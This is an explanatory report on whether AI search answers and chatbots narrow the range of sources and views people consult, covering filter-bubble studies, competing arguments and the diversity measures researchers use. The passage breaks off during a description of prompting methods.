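# Measuring whether AI answers narrow the range of sources and views people consult

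## From lists of links to written answers

For most of its history, web search gave people a ranked list of pages that matched their search terms, and they chose which to read. Search engines and chatbots now often reply with a written answer instead. A language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, writes the answer, usually drawing on web pages the system has just fetched. Publishers, researchers and the companies that run these systems disagree about how this affects the breadth of people's reading. The worry is narrowing, which here means a fall, against some stated comparison, in the range of sources or views that people see, consult, hold or write.

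Web pages differ on whether a glass of red wine a day is good for the heart. A conventional results page for that question might list ten titles, each with the name of a site and a line or two of text. The results might include a hospital's advice page, a newspaper story about a new study, a heart charity, a wine merchant's blog and the abstract of a journal article. The page doesn't resolve their differences, so the user has to judge which titles look trustworthy, how many to open, and what to conclude when the charity and the merchant disagree. Many people will open only the top link, but even they will have seen that several sites address the question.

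An AI answer to the same question is a few paragraphs long. It might begin with the conclusion that doctors do not advise drinking for heart health, mention older studies in which moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks, add that those drinkers may have been healthier to start with, and include three or four small links. The user can decide whether to believe the answer, open the links, or ask a follow-up question, but the system has already decided which pages to use and how much weight to give each. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe this as a shift from navigation, in which users choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, "reading a singular answer delivered in one voice".

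### How a system produces an AI answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation: the system fetches documents first, and the model writes its answer from them. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The system decides whether to search at all. A chatbot can answer many requests, such as defining a term, from what the model absorbed in training.
2. If it does search, it turns the question into search queries. Google breaks a complex question into several narrower ones and runs them in parallel, a technique it calls query fan-out. The wine question might become one query about heart attacks among moderate drinkers, another about current medical guidelines and a third about alcohol and blood pressure.
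3. A search index returns pages for each query, and the system selects material from them.
4. The language model receives the question together with that material and writes a single text.
5. The system attaches links to some of the pages behind the text.

Nikola Todorovic, a search director at Google, described the middle steps of this sequence (split, retrieve, combine) on a company podcast, Search Engine Journal reported. Material drops out at every stage, and the user sees only what remains. A page can rank well for one of the sub-queries but contribute nothing to the answer, with no sign to the user that it was retrieved.

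Fan-out can also widen the range of sources a system retrieves. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes Google as saying that many simultaneous queries let Search "dive deeper into the web than a traditional search". That is plausible, since five searches can turn up pages that no single search would have put in its top ten. But this describes only what the system fetches, and a reader may never learn that most of those pages exist.

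Three kinds of product work this way. An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above the links on its ordinary results page, citing a limited set of sources (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*). Google added the feature to standard search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended it to more than 100 countries by early 2025. Google decides which queries get a summary, without the user asking for one. Its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, presents the feature as a quick way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, in which an AI answer replaces the list of links and the user can ask further questions.

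A chatbot with web search, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, starts from the conversation and consults the web when needed. OpenAI introduced search in ChatGPT for paying subscribers in October 2024 and opened it to people without an account in February 2025. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, point out that only some ChatGPT sessions retrieve anything from the web. A study of ChatGPT users therefore mixes answers based on newly retrieved web pages with answers that have no identifiable source.

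These differences affect what any comparison can show. An AI Overview leaves the list of links further down the page, while someone using AI Mode or a chatbot has to look for the list elsewhere. But AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming less distinct. Google's chief executive told investors in July 2026 that the company had combined them into one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, was describing traditional search as part of the same merger. Findings about the AI Overview of 2024 may therefore not apply to what Google shows now.

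AI answers are now an ordinary part of looking things up. In May 2026, Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google's AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and its AI Mode had over 1 billion. Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, has since passed 1 billion as well, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. These counts are a poor measure of how often people rely on the answers, because someone who saw one summary in a month counts the same as someone who saw a hundred.

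Query counts are a closer measure, but a rougher one. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) explains that the company counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two figures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. For Google, the best outside estimate comes from Aral and colleagues, who found that a fixed sample of US queries produced an AI Overview 67% of the time in 2025. People also write different queries when they use AI. Google reports that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

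### Six places where narrowing could occur

"Do AI answers narrow what people consult?" is really several questions, because narrowing could set in at six different places:

1. Sources shown: the websites whose names or links appear in front of the user.
2. Sources visited: the websites the user opens.
3. Claims in the answer: the distinct statements, explanations or positions in the text. An answer on wine could give one account of the older studies or three.
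4. Questions asked: how people word what they want to know, and whether they go on to ask about anything else. "Why is red wine good for the heart?" has already ruled out half the field.
5. Opinions held: what people believe afterwards, and how far they differ from one another.
6. Texts written: the essays, posts and reports that people go on to produce, with or without an assistant's help.

Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the rest. Visits are the easiest to count, so people often use them as a proxy for the others. But a system can use a source without sending anyone to it, and the framework that Shi and colleagues propose starts from this point. A reader who would once have opened a single newspaper story about wine might now read an answer that draws on six pages. Visits would fall from one to zero, while the number of sources behind what the reader takes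 in would rise from one to six.

The number of sources is also a poor guide to the number of views. Six pages may all repeat one press release, while a single review article may lay out three rival positions. Media researchers call variety across outlets "horizontal" diversity and variety within one outlet's content "vertical" diversity, terms that *Automated Serendipity* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2018) uses. Counting websites measures only horizontal diversity.

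Readers' opinions are even further removed from the text of an answer. A one-sided answer may not change readers' minds if they distrust it or have already decided. A balanced answer read by millions could move them all toward the same cautious middle, so that their opinions converge even though the answer included every view. People who disagree about wine can also write very similar essays about it if the same assistant drafted them. And a loaded question can produce a narrow answer even when the system hasn't changed.

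At each of these places, breadth can be measured for individuals or for a whole population. Shi and colleagues draw on older research into online recommendations to show that the two can move in opposite directions, so measuring one doesn't settle the other. Each person may discover more sites than before while everybody discovers the same ones, which concentrates overall traffic on a few sites. Or each household may keep to a handful of specialist sites while different households choose different ones, which spreads overall traffic out.

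### What happened to the filter bubble

People had a similar worry about ordinary search. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalized ranking would quietly hide from people whatever did not match their past behaviour. A related term, "echo chamber", means a setting where most of what people encounter agrees with what they already think. Writers use both terms loosely, but researchers who want to test them usually use "filter bubble" for the effects of the algorithm's selection and "echo chamber" for the effects of people's own choices.

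The early evidence that Fletcher and Nielsen review gave this fear little support, although Google had personalized its results since 2005, partly using each user's past clicks. Studies that ran the same query for different users found different results, mainly because the users were in different places. A 2016 analysis by Flaxman and colleagues of the web histories of 50,000 Americans linked the use of search engines to more exposure to material from the other side of politics. Nikolov and colleagues analyzed more than 100 million clicks from 2006 to 2010 and found that people reached a broader range of sites through search than through social media.

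Fletcher and Nielsen then asked whether people who search for news get it from a wider or narrower range of sources. Using survey answers from early 2017 in Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain, they compared people who had used a search engine to look up a news story by keyword in the past week with people who had not. Respondents ticked the online outlets they had used that week from a list of about 30, and the researchers classed each outlet as left- or right-leaning by the politics of its audience. In all four countries, the searchers used more outlets and were more likely to use at least one from each side. In Britain and Germany, just under half of the searchers had used outlets from both sides, compared with a quarter of the non-searchers.

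Searchers used a more balanced mix of outlets than non-searchers, although Fletcher and Nielsen had expected personalization to tilt searchers towards their own side. In Britain and Germany, searchers used about three outlets from their preferred side for every one from the other, while non-searchers used about six. The difference in balance was statistically significant in every country studied except the United States. The researchers called the mechanism "automated serendipity", meaning that an algorithm leads people to outlets they would not otherwise have used.

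A survey taken at one time cannot show that searching caused the broader reading, since curious people may both search more and read more broadly. The researchers matched searchers with otherwise similar non-searchers and controlled for interest in news, which reduces this doubt but does not remove it. People also misremember what they read. Google was one of the project's 14 funders, though the funders had no part in the analysis.

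Direct observation came from Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a study that *Nature* published in 2023. American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results pages on their screens and recorded what they went on to open. The published version covers 275 people around the 2018 election and 418 around that of 2020, by Northeastern University's account. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did), and worked out how far apart the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican stood. These are the gaps in the 2022 version, whose samples were slightly larger:

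| Gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Search results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the 2020 gap in what Google showed people is about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in everything they visited that year is about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. The small difference in the results pages came largely from people's search terms and characteristics such as age. Even with search terms taken into account, strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did. Robertson and colleagues concluded that there were no filter bubbles here, but that people had created echo chambers for themselves to some degree.

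So the fear about search was mostly wrong, at least for political news in the countries and years that researchers examined. But most people in Fletcher and Nielsen's survey, including those who used search, did not have a particularly varied news diet. Comparing AI answers with what an ideal reader would see by opening all ten links would therefore overstate the variety that people got from search.

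The other is that the filter bubble was a fear of people seeing different things. The gap in exposure was so small partly because Google tended to show everyone the same mainstream national outlets, a pattern that Robertson and colleagues note in earlier audits too. That is reassuring about political separation, but not to someone who worries that a whole population will read one answer drawn from a few sites. Automated serendipity depended on people choosing an unfamiliar outlet from a page of links, and Fletcher and Nielsen left open whether it would last as results pages changed and more people searched by voice.

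## The main views on whether AI answers narrow what people consult

People are less likely to come across something unexpected in a written answer than in a page of links. Whether they lose anything by this depends on what they used to do with the links. Some researchers and critics hold that AI answers narrow what people consult. Google holds that the answers widen it or do no harm. Others attribute most of the narrowing to the way people word their questions.

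### One voice and fewer visits

Aral and colleagues argue that AI answers narrow what people consult. A handful of companies now decide what the single synthesized answer contains, and a fluent paragraph can hide disagreement between good sources, so readers may never learn of it. The researchers also found that AI answers linked more often to the most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. They credit AI search with speed and easier access and do not want to abolish it. But they worry that once billions of people expect to read the answer first, publishers and regulators will adapt to that habit, making it hard to undo.

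Publishers argue that AI answers could reduce the funding for original reporting. Language models combine information that other people gathered. A local newspaper, for example, uses advertising and subscription revenue to send a reporter to a planning meeting, and both sources of revenue depend on visitors. If an AI answer on Google tells readers what happened at the meeting, they may stay on Google instead of visiting the newspaper, which still has to pay for the reporting. Eventually the newspaper may stop sending the reporter, leaving no report for people to read or for AI to draw on.

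Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, calls this a transfer of value from publishers to Google. Radsch, who directs a media governance center at the Open Markets Institute, adds that few publishers can afford to leave Google's index. Her main evidence is a randomized experiment by the economists Agarwal and Sen, which found fewer clicks and no measurable benefit to users. Agarwal and Sen also warn that if Google paid for the content it uses, money and visibility might both become concentrated among large publishers, because small ones mostly cannot negotiate such deals.

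### Knowledge collapse

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) makes the most developed case that AI could narrow what people consult over the long run. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they believe is available and worth looking for. The second part matters because people don't consult sources they think aren't worth looking for, even when those sources are available. Language models tend to produce what is common in their training data, and they make it easy to get. People then look where looking is easiest, even if what they need is elsewhere.

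Peterson turned this into a simulation, which works as follows.

1. A bell-shaped curve represents the truth. Its center stands for common ideas and its long tails for rare ones.
2. In each round, each of 25 people decides whether to learn in the traditional way, to use AI, or to do neither. Traditional learning draws a sample from the whole curve. AI costs less but draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean in the default version.
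3. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, which forms a second curve.
4. People earn more the further their sample moves the public curve towards the true one. They cannot foresee this, so they judge each method by what it earned in earlier rounds.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives. It takes the existing public curve for the full range of what there is to know, and the range of the AI samples changes to match.

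Peterson measures the gap between the two curves, p and q, by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

The distance is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI was no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 if AI was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if AI was 50% cheaper.

People in the simulation can counter the narrowing because rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them, which gives anyone who notices a reason to seek them out again. Faster learning about the value of rare ideas made up for larger discounts. An AI that left out only the ideas more than two standard deviations from the mean did little harm, and without new generations the damage stayed in the tails and did not grow.

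Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and the simulation assumes that AI leaves out rare ideas. It therefore shows what would follow from narrow answers but gives no evidence that AI answers are narrow. It also overstates how thoroughly people researched before AI, because Peterson's traditional learner spends days in an archive or reads the whole book, and most people with a search engine do neither. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that something similar happens without AI when writers all rely on Google's top results, although AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

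In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar raise a related concern, that AI advice could reduce what people add to shared knowledge. In their model, a person who works something out learns about their own situation and also adds a little to what everybody knows. For example, a gardener who discovers why her tomatoes keep failing might post the explanation on a forum. If AI gives her tailored advice, she saves the effort but doesn't post anything. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) agrees that the risk is real but argues that the result depends on how far people cut back their own effort, which the economists did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

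### Google's case

Defenders of AI answers compare them with how people actually searched. They argue that an answer drawn from several pages, some of them unfamiliar, broadens what someone consults if that person used to open one link or none. They add that a good answer can prompt a second question that the person would never have typed into a search box.

Google bases its own case on this last point and on its click data. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the company's head of Search, wrote that people were searching more, asking longer and more complex questions, and seeing more links on the page. She said that total clicks from unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which the user does not quickly click back. She blamed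 contrary reports on flawed methods, isolated examples, or falls in traffic that came before the AI features.

Reid conceded that some sites were losing visitors while others gained them. She wrote that people were turning to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, and that someone who asks when the next full moon is may have no reason to open a page. According to TechWyse's *Google's Liz Reid Repeats "Bounce Clicks" Argument on Bloomberg*, she told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in April 2026 that AI Overviews were reducing "bounce clicks", which are visits that people abandon almost at once. Search Engine Journal noted that she gave no data for this claim.

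*Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November interview in which Reid distinguished pages that AI can replace from pages it can't. Reid said that a page that exists only to give the time zone in Japan is no longer much use, but that someone who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still wants to hear from other people.

Google most recently stated its position on December 1, 2026, when it began showing site owners how many clicks its AI features send them. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes Google as saying that these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Google added that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times people were shown the link) there than from Search overall. Nick Fox, a Google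 executive, had already given the weekly figure in July, and the trade site PPC Land reported the complaint that billions mean little without a total to compare them with.

*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that site owners' first figures were mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) found a much lower click-through rate for the AI features than for web search across ten sites. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) also found lower rates on most of the sites he checked, though he warns that they are not a fair sample. Neither check refutes Google's claim, which could be true even if half of all such sites did the same or worse.

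Google's statements could all be true and AI answers could still narrow what people consult. Wilson-Beales points out that the new reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced, because they do not record what people would have clicked if no AI answer had appeared. Reid's own account, in which people search more while total clicks stay level, implies that the average search leads to fewer visits. Her definition of quality also leaves out some valuable clicks. A reader who opens a second page, sees that it contradicts the first and goes back within seconds has checked a source, but by Google's standard the click was poor.

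### The question as the bottleneck

Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, who study consumer behavior, argue that the narrowing starts with the query. In *The Narrow Search Effect and How Broadening Search Promotes Belief Updating* (2025), they argue that people tend to word searches to fit what they already believe, and that both search engines and chatbots answer the question as asked. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy types "dangers of coffee" and reads about dangers. A traditional page of ten links might also have covered only dangers. On this account, the move from links to answers matters less than either Google or its critics suppose, and the remedy is to design systems that give broad answers to narrow questions.

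*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) concludes that how narrow a model's answers are depends partly on the interface people use. The models tested gave a wider range of answers when users asked for alternatives, but still left out much of the possible range.

But the interface may also affect what people ask. Aral and colleagues cite experiments by Sharma, Liao and Xiao in which people asked for a narrower set of views when they used a conversational system than when they used ordinary search. If that finding holds up, the design partly shapes the user's wording, so it makes little sense to blame only the user or only the design. The critics and the designers agree more on remedies than on causes. Aral and colleagues, for example, want labels on contested claims and a minimum number of visible links on matters such as public health.

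### When narrowing is a loss

If a results page dropped a wine merchant's blog and kept a hospital's advice, it would be narrower, but most readers would be better off. If AI answers led everyone to the same accurate sources, people would share more facts to argue from and waste less time on nonsense. Even *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which warns that a few AI systems could set the political agenda, acknowledges that uniform output "is not an issue in and of itself".

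Pluralists think variety itself helps people understand things. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or contain a part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. Even if it is wrong, having to answer it reminds people why they believe what they do. The philosopher Helen Longino made a related argument that in science, people who start from different assumptions can catch biases that none of them would notice alone.

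Kirsten and colleagues apply Longino's argument to language models, along with Kevin Zollman's warning that a community that agrees too soon may settle on the worse theory. Unlike Mill, they care only about the range of valid answers. In their best example, the models kept giving Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although mathematicians have at least 200 proofs. A student who sees only Euclid's misses techniques that would help with other problems. Kirsten and colleagues accept that one standard answer is often what a user needs, but they worry about relying on it when people want to learn, explore or compare, and when the same few examples reach a whole population.

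The two sides can easily agree on Reid's question about the next full moon. It has one right answer, and nine more pages giving the same date add almost nothing. Even Mill accepted that in mathematics there is nothing to say for the wrong side. A second source would help if the system got the date wrong, but any calendar would be enough. The pluralists have a stronger case for several sources when the question is why the moon has phases. The science is just as settled, but a diagram may help a student who is still confused after reading a paragraph.

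The Decoder reports Peterson's example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the reply "monetary policy". The answer leaves out the other explanations, though nothing in it is made up. The same problem can arise when a user asks how a government should bring inflation down. A model could reasonably answer "raise interest rates", but higher rates hurt borrowers and can put people out of work, while higher taxes or lower public spending would put the burden on other people. Someone who reads only that answer may not realize there is a choice to make.

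Those who value agreement can fairly insist that every option listed respect the evidence, since giving a crank theory equal space creates false balance. But accurate sources alone don't justify a single recommendation here, because part of the dispute is about who should pay. On a question like this, the pluralists are right that repeating one answer to millions of people is a loss, even if every sentence in it is true.

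### Where the views part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

1. Do people visit fewer websites when an AI answer appears? Radsch says they do and that the loss is serious. Google says that total traffic has held up and that the missing visits had little value.
2. Which websites do AI answers cite and send visitors to? Aral and colleagues see attention moving to the largest sites, while Reid sees it moving to forums and first-hand accounts.
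3. How many different claims do the answers contain? Aral and colleagues expect a single voice, while defenders of AI answers point to the several pages behind it.
4. Do people ask narrower questions? Leung and Urminsky expect loaded questions on any system. Reid's longer, more complex questions could mean broader curiosity, or just more clues about what the user hopes to hear.
5. Do rankings and summaries move opinions? Aral and colleagues warn that an opinionated answer can entrench what the reader already believed.
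6. Does writing with AI make texts more alike? *RAG Collapse* imagines a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and writes up the list. The article then looks like an independent human source, and the next AI answer may cite it.

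## How breadth is measured

Researchers can disagree about how broad a person's reading is because they measure breadth differently. Suppose a person reads ten articles about wine and health in a month: seven from a newspaper and one each from a hospital, a heart charity and a wine merchant. This reader used four sources but relied mostly on one. Ecologists face the same problem when they measure the diversity of a forest with four tree species, one of which accounts for most of the trunks. Research on AI answers borrows many of its measures from ecology and from the economics of competition.

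### Counting sources

The plainest measure is richness, the number of different sources. The other common measures use each source's share of the total. If pᵢ is the share of source i, then:

- Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) = Σ pᵢ²
- Inverse HHI = 1 / Σ pᵢ²
- Hill-Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The wine reader's shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so richness is 4. Squaring the shares and adding them gives an HHI of 0.52. Competition authorities square percentages instead, which multiplies the result by 10,000, to 5,200. On that scale, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market score 2,600, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Officials use that threshold to judge mergers, and it has no special meaning for what people read.

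A high HHI means little breadth, so researchers often take its inverse, which here is 1/0.52, or about 1.92. In Hill-Shannon diversity, the expression inside the brackets is the entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess where the next article will come from. The wine reader's entropy is about 0.94, and raising e to that power gives about 2.56. Both 1.92 and 2.56 are effective numbers. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that an effective number is the number of types a perfectly even collection would need to be equally diverse.

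| How the reading divides | Richness | Hill-Shannon | Inverse HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites with 25% each | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One site with 70%, three with 10% each | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| One site with 70%, thirty with 1% each | 31 | 5.11 | 2.03 |

All three measures agree when the shares are equal, but otherwise differ because they give rare sources different weights. Richness counts the merchant, with one article, the same as the newspaper, with seven. The inverse HHI mostly reflects the newspaper's dominance, because squaring shrinks small shares far more than large ones and the newspaper alone contributes 0.49 of the 0.52 total. Hill-Shannon diversity weights each source in proportion to its share and falls in between. In the last row of the table, thirty tiny sites replace three small ones. Richness rises nearly eightfold and Hill-Shannon diversity doubles, but the inverse HHI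 hardly changes.

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, treat the three as members of one family:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The number q sets how much the common sources count. Setting q to 0 gives richness, and setting it to 2 gives the inverse HHI. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is Hill-Shannon diversity. Chao and colleagues advise reporting all three. This is also good advice for studies of AI search, because a system could send a few readers to many more small sites while its biggest site stayed as dominant as before.

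Some studies report the entropy without converting it, which makes changes hard to interpret. Suppose a second wine reader has the same pattern of shares but uses four entirely different sites. Pooling the two readers doubles the Hill-Shannon number, from 2.56 to 5.12, as one would expect, but the entropy rises by only 74%, from 0.94 to 1.63. For this reason, Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not themselves diversities and that researchers should convert them into effective numbers.

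Other measures describe only how unevenly attention is spread across sources, not how many sources there are. The Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income, is Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n for n sources, which gives 0.45 for the wine reader. Shi and colleagues use the normalized HHI, (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), which gives 0.36. Both are zero whenever the shares are equal, so a person who divides their time evenly between two sites gets the same score as one who divides it evenly among a hundred. A low Gini coefficient therefore doesn't by itself show that people read widely.

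*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) separates three meanings of "diversity": variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly they occur) and disparity (how different they are from one another). It covers more than 300 papers, in which most researchers used plain counts or average distances and almost none measured balance alone. The formulas above leave out disparity, so four sources with a quarter of the reading each would score 4 whether they were four heart charities or a charity, a merchant, a newspaper and a medical journal.

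### One reader and a whole population

If 100 people all read the same two websites, individual breadth and population breadth are both two. If each person instead reads one website that nobody else reads, individual breadth falls to one and population breadth rises to 100. In ecology, a region's diversity equals the average diversity of its locations times a factor for how much those locations differ. With people in place of locations, that factor is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

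Shi and colleagues analyzed browsing records and found that, across all households pooled together, visits that began in ChatGPT were less concentrated than visits that began in Google. Within a household in a given week, the ChatGPT visits were no less concentrated, and among households that clicked more often they were more concentrated. The most likely explanation is that different households went to different specialist sites. A researcher with only the pooled figures might have concluded that ChatGPT was broadening each person's reading.

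Individual answers can mislead in the opposite direction. A system might cite ten news outlets every time, which looks generous, but always the same ten. To catch this, *Web search in Latin America* (2026) takes every pair of responses and works out the chance that an outlet picked at random from one matches an outlet picked at random from the other:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| · |Sⱼ|)

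Here n is the number of responses, Sᵢ is the set of outlets in response i, and the sum runs over all pairs of different responses. The effective number of outlets is 1/C. For the system that always cites the same ten outlets, C is 1/10 and the effective number is 10, no matter how many questions people ask. If no two responses shared an outlet, C would be zero and the effective number infinite, so the measure needs enough responses for some outlets to recur.

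Population breadth and overlap between people can also rise together if people take in more overall. If each of the 100 solitary readers added the same second site, the population would go from 100 sites to 101, and every pair of readers would share one. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that generative AI search made news readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common. The effective number of topics, judged by the sources the answers cited, was about three higher than in the control group's reading.

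### Counting claims

To measure the range of views, researchers have to decide when two differently worded sentences make the same claim. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped a model's answers by meaning to tell real uncertainty from rewording. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, adapted the idea to measure epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of answers. Their method has four steps.

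1. Collect answers. The researchers took 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and put each into 200 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as asking for an essay.
2. Split them. A language model breaks each answer into single claims, working through three sentences at a time.
3. Group the claims. A smaller model checks each new claim against the six most similar earlier ones. Two claims belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
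4. Score the groups. Each group's share of all the claims becomes a pᵢ, and Hill-Shannon diversity gives the effective number of distinct claims.

Two sentences count as the same claim only if each entails the other. "Moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks" and "heart attacks were rarer among moderate drinkers" meet this test. "Moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks, but only because they were healthier to begin with" entails the first sentence but not the reverse, so the two count as different claims. This distinction is useful because the extra clause changes what a reader should conclude.

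The scores also depend on how many claims the researchers collect. Suppose one model has a small stock of claims about wine and another has a large one. A thousand claims may exhaust the first model's stock, while the second would keep producing new ones. Comparing the two at a thousand claims each understates the difference.

Wright and colleagues deal with this by comparing samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the fraction of everything a model produces, weighted by how often it produces it, that belongs to groups already in the sample. One minus the coverage, as *Rarefaction and Standardization* puts it for species, is the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate relies on the rarest groups:

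C = 1 − (f₁/n) · [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

In this formula, C is coverage, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim and f₂ is the number with two. If a model's 100 claims include 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, coverage is about 0.80, so roughly one in five further claims would belong to a new group. If another model's 100 claims include only five groups of one and two groups of two, its coverage is about 0.95. To compare the models fairly, the researchers would discard claims at random from the second sample until its coverage also fell to 0.80, a method called rarefaction. *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity* recommends coverage, together with Hill numbers, over the older indices that many ecologists still use.

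Rarefaction cannot make up for a sample with too little coverage. Wright and colleagues compared the models' answers with web pages, which had much lower coverage. Trimming every model to that level would have discarded most of the data, so they trimmed the web pages only when the pages' coverage exceeded the lowest of any model. They treat the resulting score for search as a minimum.

### Errors in automatic grouping

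Wright and colleagues had too many claims, 70 million, to check all the groups by hand. Two people rated small samples, a third settled disagreements, and a language model that roughly matched the human ratings checked about 15,000 more. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, where 4 means that most of the claims in a group share at least one piece of information. But 13.79% of the leftover claims that the model compared with a group should have been in that group.

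Grouping different claims together makes answers look narrower than they are, while leaving a claim out of its group makes them look broader because the claim counts as a new idea. A left-out claim often forms a group of one, which also lowers the estimate of coverage. If one model paraphrases more freely than another, missed matches could make it seem more diverse when it only has a larger vocabulary. The human ratings were also less reliable than the averages suggest. The two raters' cohesion scores had a correlation of only 0.44 before the third rater stepped in, although the two agreed 87% of the time on whether a leftover claim belonged.

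An approach that takes less computation uses embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that the closeness of two texts can be measured. However, closeness is a poor test of agreement. Wright and colleagues found that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added had a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" still gave 0.805. When they grouped their claims by embedding alone, cohesion fell to 3.48, but the share of missed claims also fell, to 0.4%.

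This matters for studies that compare whole answers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports median similarities between 0.70 and 0.81 for AI answers to the same questions from different search engines and in different languages. The study used a different embedding model and longer texts, so its scores can't be compared directly with the Shannon figures, but answers with scores like these could still disagree on an important point. The model also processed only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, so qualifications near the end of a long answer had no effect on the score. Grouping answers by entailment is slower but much better suited to counting views.

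### Covering the valid answers

A model that invented facts could do well on a count of claims, because each invention would add to the total. Kirsten and colleagues avoid this by counting only valid answers. If A is the set of all valid answers to a question and A′ is the set of answers a system gives, its coverage is the part of A that appears in A′. This differs from the sample coverage used in rarefaction. They call a system narrow when the number of valid answers it gives, |A ∩ A′|, is below some threshold τ. They set no universal value for τ, since ten answers might be plenty for a quick recommendation but too few for a literature review.

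Nobody has the full set of valid answers to most questions, so Kirsten and colleagues used substitutes. For "name a well-known physicist", they used Wikipedia's list of physicists. For mathematical proofs, which can be worded in endless ways, they sorted answers by strategy. The substitutes are incomplete. Wikipedia, for example, had only 12 of the 200 or more proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Kirsten and colleagues argue that these gaps make their coverage figures too high, if anything. That is true as long as the models do no better on the missing answers than on the listed ones, which seems likely for physicists, because models tend to name famous people. That assumption would be risky for a list drawn up in one country and applied to answers about another.

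Two of the researchers checked the automatic labelling on 100 outputs. They agreed with each other on 98 and, after discussing the other two, with the automatic label on all 100. This result does not carry over to contested topics, because picking out a physicist's name is easier than deciding whether two claims about inflation are equivalent.

How people ask also affects how many valid answers they get. Kirsten and colleagues tested four ways of asking:

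- By default, they sent the same request many times in separate conversations, as many different users might.
- In a follow-up conversation, they kept asking whether the model could suggest a different person.
- In a single request, they asked for ten different responses at once.
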